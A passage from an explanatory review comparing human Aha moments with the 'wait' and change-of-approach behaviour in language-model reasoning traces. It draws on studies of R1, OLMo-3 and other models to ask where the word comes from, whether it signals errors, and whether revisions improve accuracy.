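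McGuinness and colleagues also gave the same people a task without a correct answer, inventing unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. Two independent judges rated the ideas. The average correlation between the strength of the Aha and the quality of the response was 0.16, down from 0.59 on the word puzzles. The Aha was far more closely tied to people's opinion of their own ideas. For each additional point of insight, people rated their own ideas 0.27 points more creative on a five-point scale, while the judges' rating rose by 0.08.

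McGuinness and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory when they reanalysed diary data from 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. The participants had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks, then rated the ideas again six months later. The writers' ratings of their Aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale, whereas the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists' Aha feelings are more reliable because physicists more often work on problems with a definite answer. But writers and physicists differ in many other ways, and the physicists' ratings of their other ideas rose too.

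False insights are common even on problems that have an answer. Of the 281 solutions that the Bergen students reported as insights, 121 were wrong. The students then saw four possible explanations of the trick, including the correct one. When their own solution had been wrong, they said they had picked the option closest to it in 63% of the cases with an Aha and 51% of those without, so a mistaken Aha seems to make people somewhat harder to correct.

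The same students were more confident after an Aha (78 out of 100, against 69), although the instructions had not mentioned confidence. Hedne and colleagues also tested how well each student's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It did better than chance for solutions without an Aha, but not for solutions with one. They conclude that people know less about the accuracy of their insights than of their other solutions. That goes beyond the evidence, because the difference was not significant among the students who had scores for both kinds of solution.

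Danek and Wiley studied in 2017 whether false insights feel different from true ones. According to a summary by Kizilirmak and colleagues, surprise was more typical of Aha experiences with wrong answers, while relief from tension was more typical of those with right answers. These differences are averages across many solutions, so a person would be taking a risk by relying on them to judge a single one.

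An Aha can even make an unrelated claim seem more believable. In a 2020 experiment by Laukkonen and colleagues, people judged whether statements were true, and some statements had a scrambled key word, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". Solving the anagram reveals the word "lithium" but gives no evidence about how light the metal is. Yet people who unscrambled the key word rated the statement as more likely to be true than ordinary statements, whether or not it was true. The effect was strongest when unscrambling the word had produced an Aha.

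### What sets off the feeling

A theory published in the journal *Cognition* in September 2026 would explain why the feeling is so often right and yet so easy to mislead. According to *Aha! moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors* (2026), people who work on a problem also maintain an estimate of their own ability to solve it and a prediction of how long it will take. An Aha occurs when they finish much sooner than predicted. In its simplest form:

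prediction error = expected solution time − actual solution time

A solver who expects to need two minutes but has the answer after ten seconds makes a large positive prediction error. The theory compares this to the error signal in reward learning when a reward is larger than expected, which would explain the pleasure of an Aha moment. Two large preregistered experiments found the predicted link between such errors and Aha moments.

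*The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues, 2024) provides independent support. In this study, 160 Russian speakers solved picture-and-word puzzles, such as the Russian equivalent of "KNOW LEDGE" (solution: "a gap in knowledge"). They rated each puzzle's difficulty within five seconds of seeing it and again once they had the answer. The stronger the Aha, the more their difficulty rating had dropped. Their first rating also predicted their solution time less well when the Aha was strong, as it should if those solutions came unexpectedly fast. However, the second rating may partly reflect hindsight, because many puzzles look easy once one knows the answer.

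Restructuring could produce such an error, since a new reading of the problem may suddenly make the answer easy to find, but so could a lucky first idea on a problem that looked hard. A wrong answer that the solver accepts too quickly might also produce one, which would explain false insights. The theory is less convincing for answers that people don't find themselves. When Kizilirmak and colleagues showed participants the solution to a puzzle they had failed to solve, 57% of those solutions still produced an Aha, although the participants hadn't solved anything sooner than expected. Moroshkina and colleagues prefer a broader version of the theory that covers these cases, in which the Aha reflects an unexpected gain in how easily the mind processes the problem, whether the person found the answer or read it.

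### When the feeling and the change come apart

Some experiments do find that the Aha accompanies a sudden change in how people see the problem, as restructuring theory predicts. Kizilirmak and colleagues describe one in which people watched magic tricks and rated how relevant various verbs were to performing them. The ratings shifted to the right verbs more suddenly for tricks that people solved with an Aha than for the others. Danek and her colleagues found similar results more than once, though another team that used repeated ratings found no such relation.

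In Wiley and Miller's study of four puzzles, Aha ratings were highest among students whose first move was already right. If the Aha marked restructuring, the ratings should have been highest among students who started with a wrong idea, changed course and then succeeded. On two of the puzzles, both matchstick equations, students who changed course and found the solution gave no higher ratings than students who got the answer wrong. Wiley and Miller conclude that the Aha feeling is tied more closely to being right than to restructuring, and that people infer it from cues such as pleasure and ease.

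Ormerod and Ross conclude more generally that the Aha is a poor marker of how someone solved a problem. They cite a comparison by Webb and colleagues in which people reported the most insight on anagrams and the least on classic insight problems, less even than on classic non-insight problems. In another study they cite, about as many people reported an insight after an impasse as without one. They also object that researchers reason in a circle if they call a solution insightful because it came with the feeling, then treat the feeling as evidence of a special process. The philosopher U. T. Place had warned in 1956 against mistaking a description of an experience for a description of what literally goes on inside the person. Ormerod and Ross accept that the feeling tends to accompany certain kinds of unconscious processing, but they want psychologists to study it separately from the steps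 by which people find new ideas.

In people, the outward sign and the underlying change can each occur without the other. So when a reasoning model writes "aha" and carries on exactly as before, that mismatch alone can't show that its other reconsiderations are empty. An "aha" followed by a correct answer doesn't show that the model saw the problem in a new way either, since people also report the feeling after a lucky first move. Warmth ratings have one advantage over these announcements because the solver gives them at fixed intervals, before knowing how the attempt will end. Researchers can take comparable readings of a model's confidence throughout its trace, whether or not it has written anything about being unsure.

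## Where does the word "wait" come from, and what does it signal?

Most self-correction moments in R1's traces open with "wait". Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, searched the model's outputs for 17 expressions such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again", and "wait" made up about 97% of what they found. Claims about where self-correction comes from therefore often rest on counts of "wait".

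*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tracked ten reflective words, including "wait", "but" and "check", and found that their total count rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers inferred that reinforcement learning plays a key role in producing long traces.

The researchers did not adjust the total for answer length, so its rise is less impressive than it looks. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's correct answers to a set of maths questions were about eight times as long as its base model's, and longer answers contain more of every word. Length can't explain the sudden spike in "wait", but a word can be rare at the start of training without being new to the model.

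### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues put 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Before that training, it wrote "Aha! I can use this" in one answer. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction does nothing for the mathematics, so the passage looks like an imitation of human writing. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their search list because it produced too many false matches, so these examples don't show how often the base model wrote it. Even "check again" could produce a false match, for example when a model was only describing a loop that tries one number after another.

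Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero, but it was not reliably associated with better answers. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half of these questions, answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. The reflection may still have helped, because it may be more common in attempts that are already going badly.

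*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) studied an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. The researchers took 40 checkpoints, or saved copies, of the OLMo-2 models. They gave each one worked solutions with a small planted error that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," and let the model continue. They tested each checkpoint on six problem sets, and in 231 of the 240 pairings the model recovered at least once. When they used the models' own mistakes instead, on questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong, the figure was 154 of 240. Both counts are lenient, because one recovery in a whole problem set was enough and any correct answer counted, even if the model had ignored the faulty working and started afresh. Still, recovery from planted errors became more common as pretraining went on.

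Because the researchers added the "Wait," themselves, the main experiment shows how the models responded to the word but can't show that they would have written it on their own. On one set of school maths problems, the team also tried adding nothing, or adding "Wait, I made a mistake". The bare "Wait," prompted the models to acknowledge an error only some of the time. When a checkpoint did so, it performed about as well as after the full admission; otherwise, it performed about as well as with nothing added.

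Finished models without reasoning training can also repair errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the first 100 tokens of a model's solution and had the model continue as if it had written them itself. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, noted that the problem said 1.2, and corrected the rate to $12. Some of these models wrote "Wait a minute" without being prompted to.

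But they failed more often than they succeeded. On primary-school maths problems, a planted error cut Llama's accuracy from 96.4% to 43.1% and cut the accuracy of Command R7B, a much smaller model, from 88.0% to 10.8%. R1 dropped only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Reasoning training probably explains much of R1's advantage, but R1 is also by far the largest of the models tested. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, reached 66.4% when it continued its own openings and only 24.0% when another model had written them. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often failed to begin its usual self-questioning when the style was unfamiliar. In QwQ, writing style and the ability to correct errors seem to depend on each other.

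Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some of a model's attempts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this matters using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, began at a similarly low level and went through the same reinforcement learning, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen had checked results and backtracked from the start, which Llama had rarely done.

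Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama, training it further on traces chosen to show checking, backtracking and two other habits. After that, reinforcement learning brought it level with Qwen. This worked even when every example solution was wrong, but examples filled with meaningless placeholder tokens did not help. So the improvement came from the habits rather than from correct answers or extra length.

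These habits don't require any particular wording. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one worked. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a replication of R1's training in which the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the "Wait, wait" style of DeepSeek's famous passage.

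### Tracing the word through training

The early studies looked for reflective behaviour, but Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "wait" itself in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They sampled answers to competition maths problems from 120 models and counted "wait", in all its spellings, per 1,000 tokens. They treated the word as absent if a model wrote it less than once per 20,000 tokens.

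| How the model got its final training | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

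The 18 zero-RL runs were otherwise successful, with a median accuracy gain of 42.9 percentage points. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its starting score was low partly because the prompt format did not suit the base model. It wrote "wait" 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the same base on traces from R1, and that model reached a similar accuracy, 89.5%, but wrote "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens.

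Zero-RL models could still correct themselves using other words, or without announcing it. Kou and colleagues found almost no "hmm" or "hold on" in their zero-RL runs either. They also searched for reflective words at the start of sentences, and nearly all the ones they found were "however". Only one model did not start using "wait" regularly after fine-tuning on traces, and it tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

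The most detailed history of "wait" comes from OLMo-3, a model family whose checkpoints the Allen Institute for AI has released from every stage of training. During pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate jumped to 4.03 during mid-training, a later stage with a different mix of data. That mix included reasoning traces, which are the obvious source, but Kou and colleagues caution that they traced the word only to a stage of training, not to particular examples. Human annotators judged 15 of 27 uses from mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 from pretraining.

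Zero-RL then raised the frequency of "wait" from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens in the finished base model to a peak of 17.0, and it was 12.4 in the final checkpoint. On one problem that three checkpoints all solved in traces of similar length, the word appeared 10 times in the base model, 16 times partway through training and 36 times at the end. Its use also became more perfunctory. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final checkpoint also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was never in doubt.

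This growth depends on training details. Zero-RL also raised the rate in Xiaomi's MiMo model from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning on the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps, "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting rate. By the same step, the developers' run had raised it to 1.58 times that starting rate.

Reinforcement learning can even stop a model from using "wait". Kou and colleagues took a small base model that did not use the word and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it never used the word in 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

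"Wait" still disappeared when Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much higher token limit and looked only at finished answers. In the first experiment, nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the limit and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter answers, which could have explained the word's disappearance. In this case "wait" had been little more than a way to start a sentence. Harmless habits that serve no purpose can spread under this kind of training, but the seeded "wait" shows that they can also disappear.

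General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the only exception among the 18 runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that this behavior was latent in the base model, which was pretrained on a large share of reasoning and synthetic data, but they could not confirm that this data included reasoning traces. Their own zero-RL run from the same base model ended at only 0.03 per 1,000, so the base model alone doesn't explain the exception.

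R1-Zero was not among the 120 models. Liu and colleagues' examples show that its base model could already write "wait", so reinforcement learning probably made the word more frequent there too. But this is an inference from much smaller models, since the largest in the zero-RL comparison has 32 billion parameters and R1-Zero has more than 20 times as many.

### What the word signals

A model may have picked up "wait" from its training data and still write it mainly where something has gone wrong, just as a child learns "ouch" from other people and still uses it to signal pain. The word's origin is therefore a separate question from what it signals, and Kou and colleagues planted errors to test the second.

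One experiment paired the correct opening of a solution with a copy containing one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and a revision marker within the next two sentences counted as a hit after the error and as a false alarm after the correct version. In the OLMo-3 zero-RL run, the hit rate for "wait" alone rose from 47.1% in the base model to 73.7% at the final checkpoint, while the false-alarm rate rose from 19.9% to 25.4%.

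A model that wrote "wait" more often everywhere would raise both rates without getting any better at detecting errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two effects. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well the alarm distinguishes errors from correct steps:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. If the two rates are equal, *d*′ is 0 and the word carries no information about errors. At the final checkpoint, *z*(73.7%) is 0.63 and *z*(25.4%) is −0.66, so *d*′ is 1.29. For the base model, *d*′ is 0.77.

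The criterion, *c*, measures how readily the alarm goes off, with lower values meaning more readily:

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

It fell from 0.46 to 0.01. So the final checkpoint distinguishes errors from correct steps better than the base model, but it writes "wait" on weaker evidence. Before the experiment, Kou and colleagues predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common, but the result contradicts this prediction.

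When errors are rare, most steps followed by "wait" can be correct even if "wait" is more likely to follow a wrong step. If 100 out of 1,000 steps were wrong, then at the final checkpoint's rates "wait" would follow about 74 of the wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones. Of those 303 steps, 24% would be wrong. At the base model's rates, the figure would be 21%.

The word is still informative, since a step followed by "wait" has about a one in four chance of being wrong, compared with one in ten for all steps. The absence of "wait" is informative too, since 6.8% of the steps without it would be wrong at the base model's rates and 3.8% at the final checkpoint's. Training did more to reduce the number of errors not followed by "wait" than to make each "wait" a reliable sign of one. These figures depend on how common errors are. If half the steps were wrong, 74% of those followed by "wait"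 at the final checkpoint would be errors.

These figures may overstate how reliably the model flags errors. Kou and colleagues planted only arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a flawed plan or a mistake the model tends to make. If the model catches fewer of its own errors and raises just as many false alarms, the 24% is too high. The result also comes from a single training run. When OLMo-3's developers instead applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, the sensitivity of revision markers as a group changed much less, from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion one. Anyone who wants to treat "wait" as a warning therefore has to measure its reliability in the particular model.

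### Does the word itself prompt a revision?

"Wait" could follow errors because the model has detected them, or it could trigger a revision whether or not there is an error. To distinguish these possibilities, Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step where the model had originally continued without revising.

They first used a program to check whether the model changed the value it had just calculated. At the final OLMo-3 checkpoint, "Wait," led to changes no more often than "Next," (difference −1.2 percentage points, 95% interval −4.5 to 2.0). But the program was too unreliable for this result to show that the word has no effect of its own. A language model reviewed 50 of the changes the program had flagged and confirmed only 5. In another set of passages, the program missed all 19 changes that the same reviewer identified.

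The other measure gave the opposite result. A language model judge, which was not shown the inserted word, assessed whether the next three sentences revised the step. It found revisions after 20.8% of "Wait," insertions and 5.5% of "Next," insertions at the final checkpoint, compared with 11.7% and 5.0% at the base. "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait," at the final checkpoint, so if the judge's labels are right, the effect isn't specific to one word. But on passages that human annotators had also labelled, the judge detected only 27% of the revisions. Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and neither measure is good enough to settle the question.

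The same judge also got the direction of a trend wrong. Ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences from the base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint, without knowing which model had written them. When their labels were weighted to represent the full traces, the share of sentences that revise something rose from 1.3% for the base model to 15.9% for the later checkpoint. With the judge's labels for the same sentences, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the judge labeled many of the base model's sentences as revisions when the annotators did not. With labels from a second judge, from a different model family, the share rose, as it did with the annotators' labels.

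The human estimate for the later checkpoint rests on so few sentences that its 95% interval runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The first judge still agreed fairly well with the annotators on individual sentences, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher who checked only that score might have trusted the judge and reported that revisions became rarer during training.

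## Are answers more often right when the model changes its approach midway?

Counting "wait" can't show whether reconsidering helps. In a paper released in January 2026 and published in the ACL conference proceedings that July, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro sorted more than a million traces by whether the model changed its approach partway, then compared how often each kind ended in a correct answer. Traces with a change were usually correct less often. This is weaker evidence against self-correction than it sounds, because a model may change its approach mainly when an attempt is already failing.

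### How the experiment worked

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained three small models with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The smallest model learned three tasks, each in a separate training run, while the larger two learned only maths.

- **Cryptic crosswords.** The surface meaning of a clue misleads the solver. "Shoe liner at home on fish" gives INSOLE, from IN ("at home") and SOLE (a fish). The test had 130 clues.
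- **Maths.** The test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.
- **Rush Hour.** The solver slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. The test had 500 boards, and the model had to find a shortest solution.

The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps. At each checkpoint, the model attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, the highest of which was 0.7. Temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable next token. At 0, it always picks the most probable one.

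To find strategy shifts, a program first searched each trace for phrases such as "wait", "scratch that" or "this fails because". If it found one, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning model had then materially revised its plan. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. Switching from completing the square to factoring would count as a shift. The instructions for human annotators excluded small arithmetic fixes such as "Wait, half of 2 is 1".

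GPT-4o's labels were fairly stable when the researchers reworded its instructions, with an agreement score of about 0.73 (1 is perfect). They also matched the majority vote of human annotators well (0.79), but this comparison covered only 20 traces. Individual annotators agreed with one another less (0.42), so people often differ about what counts as a change of approach.

A shift alone was not enough for an "Aha!" moment. For a problem *q* and a checkpoint *k*, the formal definition has three conditions:

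1. *Prior failures*: at every earlier checkpoint, the share of correct attempts at *q* was below a threshold δ₁.
2. *Prior stability*: at every earlier checkpoint, the share of attempts with a shift was below δ₂.
3. *Performance gain*: at checkpoint *k*, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) is greater than δ₃.

In one of the printed examples, the problem is to find the minimum of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d, where the four numbers are positive and add up to 1. The model first gets infinity, writes that this is not a minimum, and switches to a standard inequality between averages, which gives the correct answer, 64. Of the eight attempts, this was the only one with a shift and the only correct one. The 87.5-point gain in accuracy, from 12.5% overall to 100% with a shift, comes from this single trace.

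The definition covers only breakthroughs during training, a narrower category than self-correction. A model that learned early to correct itself on a problem would often shift and often succeed, so it could never have an "Aha!" on that problem later. The paper likens its definition to restructuring in people, but none of the conditions tests whether the model came to represent the problem differently.

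### What the traces showed

Across all three trained models, 6.31% of traces contained a shift in approach. The smallest model answered correctly in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without one. According to a conference poster by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, only 0.45% to 2.80% of that model's problem-checkpoint pairs met the formal definition of an "Aha!" moment at the highest temperature, depending on the thresholds used.

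The results for each task show that the contrast between 2.57% and 16.44% is misleading. The table includes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers tested but did not train.

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Correct, with a shift | Correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
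| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Maths | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | Maths | 2.51% | 33.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | 4.96% | 20.4% | 54.3% |

About 83% of the smallest model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift. If its shifted traces had been correct as often as its unshifted traces on each task, they would still have scored only about 5.2% overall, so roughly four-fifths of the pooled gap comes from the mix of tasks. The maths rows are better evidence, and they show a large gap for every model.

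Crosswords are the exception, since the smallest model was right more often when it shifted. Shifted traces did best relative to the others at temperature 0, where they were 28 points ahead, but they were 4.5 points behind at 0.7. However, the eight attempts at each clue should be nearly identical at temperature 0, so the 197 shifted traces there may include only about 25 distinct ones. The paper's results are also inconsistent. Its main comparison puts shifted crossword traces 10.5 points ahead, while its analysis of uncertainty puts them 6.2 points behind, with the same number of traces from the same model.

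Shifts did not become helpful later in training. At temperature 0.7, the accuracy gap stayed near or below zero at every checkpoint. The regression adjusts for the training step but assumes that a shift has the same effect at every step, so the evidence against a late improvement comes from the checkpoint-by-checkpoint comparison.

Shifts did not reliably help when the model was uncertain either. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the 20% of maths traces with the highest entropy, traces with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than traces without one, compared with 22.9 points less accurate in the rest. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, they could not distinguish the deficit in this high-entropy group from no effect.

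### How far these models represent reasoning models

Reinforcement learning improved these models only slightly. The smallest model's maths score rose from 31% to 35%, and its Rush Hour score from 0.00% to 0.01%. Successful zero-RL runs, such as those Kou and colleagues compared, raise accuracy far more. The Qwen2.5 family also rarely uses "wait", and zero-RL seldom introduces the word. A search that starts from such phrases will find few shifts in these models and miss any change of approach that the model doesn't mark with one.

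The prompts also make it hard to call the shifts spontaneous. All three told the model to try again if a check failed, and the crossword prompt supplied the sentence to begin with. One of that prompt's worked examples also wrongly presents NEAR as hidden in "planet early", where those letters are not next to each other.

R1 should have been the most informative test, but its results are hard to interpret. Its shift rate on MATH-500 is 0.00% to 0.25% in the main text, 4.96% in the results table and 4.70% to 5.17% in the appendix. Even more oddly, its accuracy on MATH-500 is about 54% here, compared with 97.3% in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The maths prompt imposed a limit of 750 tokens and a strict answer format, and R1 normally writes much longer traces, so it was probably not working in its usual way. The judge also saw only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so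 it would have missed any later shift.

### Why a lower score need not mean harm

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and gets 60 right without a shift in approach. The other 40 start to go wrong, and in 20 of those the model detects trouble and changes its approach, which corrects 8. Shifted attempts are correct 40% of the time (8 of 20), and unshifted ones 75% (60 of 80). A comparison like the one above would show shifted attempts as 35 points less accurate, although the shifts raised total accuracy from 60% to 68%.

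The same counts could also come from a model whose changes of approach do harm. Suppose 75 of the 100 attempts would succeed if the model never changed its approach, and it changes its approach in 20 attempts chosen at random. Fifteen of those 20 would otherwise have succeeded, but the change makes 7 of them fail.

| | Shifts rescue failing attempts | Shifts spoil attempts at random |
|---|---|---|
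| Correct if the model never shifted | 60 | 75 |
| Correct with a shift | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct without a shift | 60 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Correct in total | 68 | 68 |
| Effect of shifting | +8 | −7 |

Only the first and last rows differ, and sorting finished traces can't reveal either one. To fill in the first row, a researcher would have to go back to the point just before each shift and make the model continue without shifting.

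d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro partly address this with problem fixed effects, a statistical adjustment that compares attempts only with other attempts at the same problem. It removes differences in difficulty between problems. Imagine a hard problem on which the model succeeds 10% of the time and shifts in 40 of 100 attempts, and an easy one on which it succeeds 90% of the time and shifts in 10 of 100. Even if shifting has no effect at all, 26% of the shifted attempts will be correct and 58% of the others. Within each problem the two rates are equal, so the adjustment correctly finds no effect.

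On the real maths traces, the adjustment reduces the deficit from 18.4 points to 8.3 for the smallest model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. Much of the apparent harm therefore came from the models shifting more on problems they found hard.

The remaining difference could still be due to selection. All 100 attempts in the example were at one problem, so fixed effects would leave the misleading 40% and 75% unchanged. The adjustment cannot account for whether an attempt had already gone wrong before the model changed its approach.

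Some of the paper's data suggest that shifts are more a sign that an attempt is going wrong than a cause of its failure. The researchers had the models answer each problem again after a prompt to reconsider. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct in 20.4% of the maths traces with a shift and 65.5% of those without. On the second pass, the figures for the same two groups were 25.6% and 67.1%. If the shifts had ruined promising attempts, a second try should have closed more of the gap, unless the model carried over errors from its first trace.

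Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar pattern with trace length. They repeatedly sampled answers from their own model until one was shorter than a set number of tokens, and accuracy was lower when they allowed longer traces. On one question they examined closely, the model took the right approach immediately under a limit of 4,000 tokens but backtracked a lot under a limit of 8,000. They suggest that in short traces the model tends to have been on track from the start, while long traces contain mistakes that led it to backtrack.

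The negative link also weakens when other researchers measure self-correction differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces on two sets of reasoning tasks, adjusting for the problem, the model and the length of the trace. The density of self-corrections did not differ reliably between correct and incorrect traces on either set, but on one set the incorrect traces contained more hedging words. Because self-corrections make a trace longer, adjusting for length may hide part of their effect.

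Another way around the problem is to compare answers within a single trace. *First Try Matters* (2025) checks whether a model's final answer is any better than the first one it reaches in the same trace, which avoids mixing good attempts with bad ones. It concludes, as its title says, that the first try matters. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on difficult ones, so difficulty doesn't always increase both reflection and errors. But the method only assesses reflection after the first answer, so it can't measure the benefit of a change of approach that led to that answer.

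### Making the model reconsider

Experimenters can avoid selection by choosing when the model reconsiders. For the second pass, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step" to every problem, whether or not the first attempt had succeeded.

On maths, a second pass raised the smallest model's accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right answers wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 points on Rush Hour. In a smaller maths test, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points, but Llama lost 4.2.

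It is unclear how much of the gain came from the cue. The appendix includes results for three other wordings but none for a second pass without a cue. A completely fresh attempt should on average be no more accurate than the first, so chance alone doesn't explain an 8-point rise. But if the model could build on its first trace, the second pass may have raised accuracy just by letting it finish attempts that had hit the 750-token limit.

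The maths gain was 15.4 points in the fifth of cases with the highest entropy, where the model had been most uncertain, and 5.8 points in the rest. The uncertain cases also started from a lower accuracy, so there were more errors to fix. Entropy had no clear link to success on the second pass in a regression that accounted for the first answer and the problem, although the link was strong in a smaller test of the three other cues.

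Researchers were asking models to check their own answers well before reasoning models existed. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On primary-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept models from revising answers that were already right. When Huang, Chen and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

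Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also argued that any method that uses several responses should beat a majority vote among the same number of responses. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

By June 2026, results had improved for at least some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that prompting them to revise their answers improved the pooled results on all seven measures. Revision helped most on SAT problems, where it removed about two-thirds of the models' errors. In these problems, the solver must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is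 easy to check. However, the researchers compared revision with a single first answer, so they didn't match the amount of computation, as Huang and colleagues require.

Whether revision pays depends on three quantities. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *s*

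Revision helps only if *a* is below *r* / (*r* + *s*). A model that is usually right has fewer errors to repair than correct answers to lose. The following rates come from the published counts for the forced second pass and from two of Stav and colleagues' results. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, here in multiple-choice form.

| Model and task | Correct at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Correct afterwards |
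|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | 40.0% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |

After the cue, Qwen2.5-1.5B corrected 23% of its wrong answers and made 23% of its right answers wrong. Its accuracy rose because two-thirds of its initial answers were wrong. At the same rates, the cue would have lowered its accuracy if more than about half of those answers had been right. Mistral Large, by contrast, corrected half of its wrong answers on SAT and made very few right answers wrong, as one would expect if it could check its answers.

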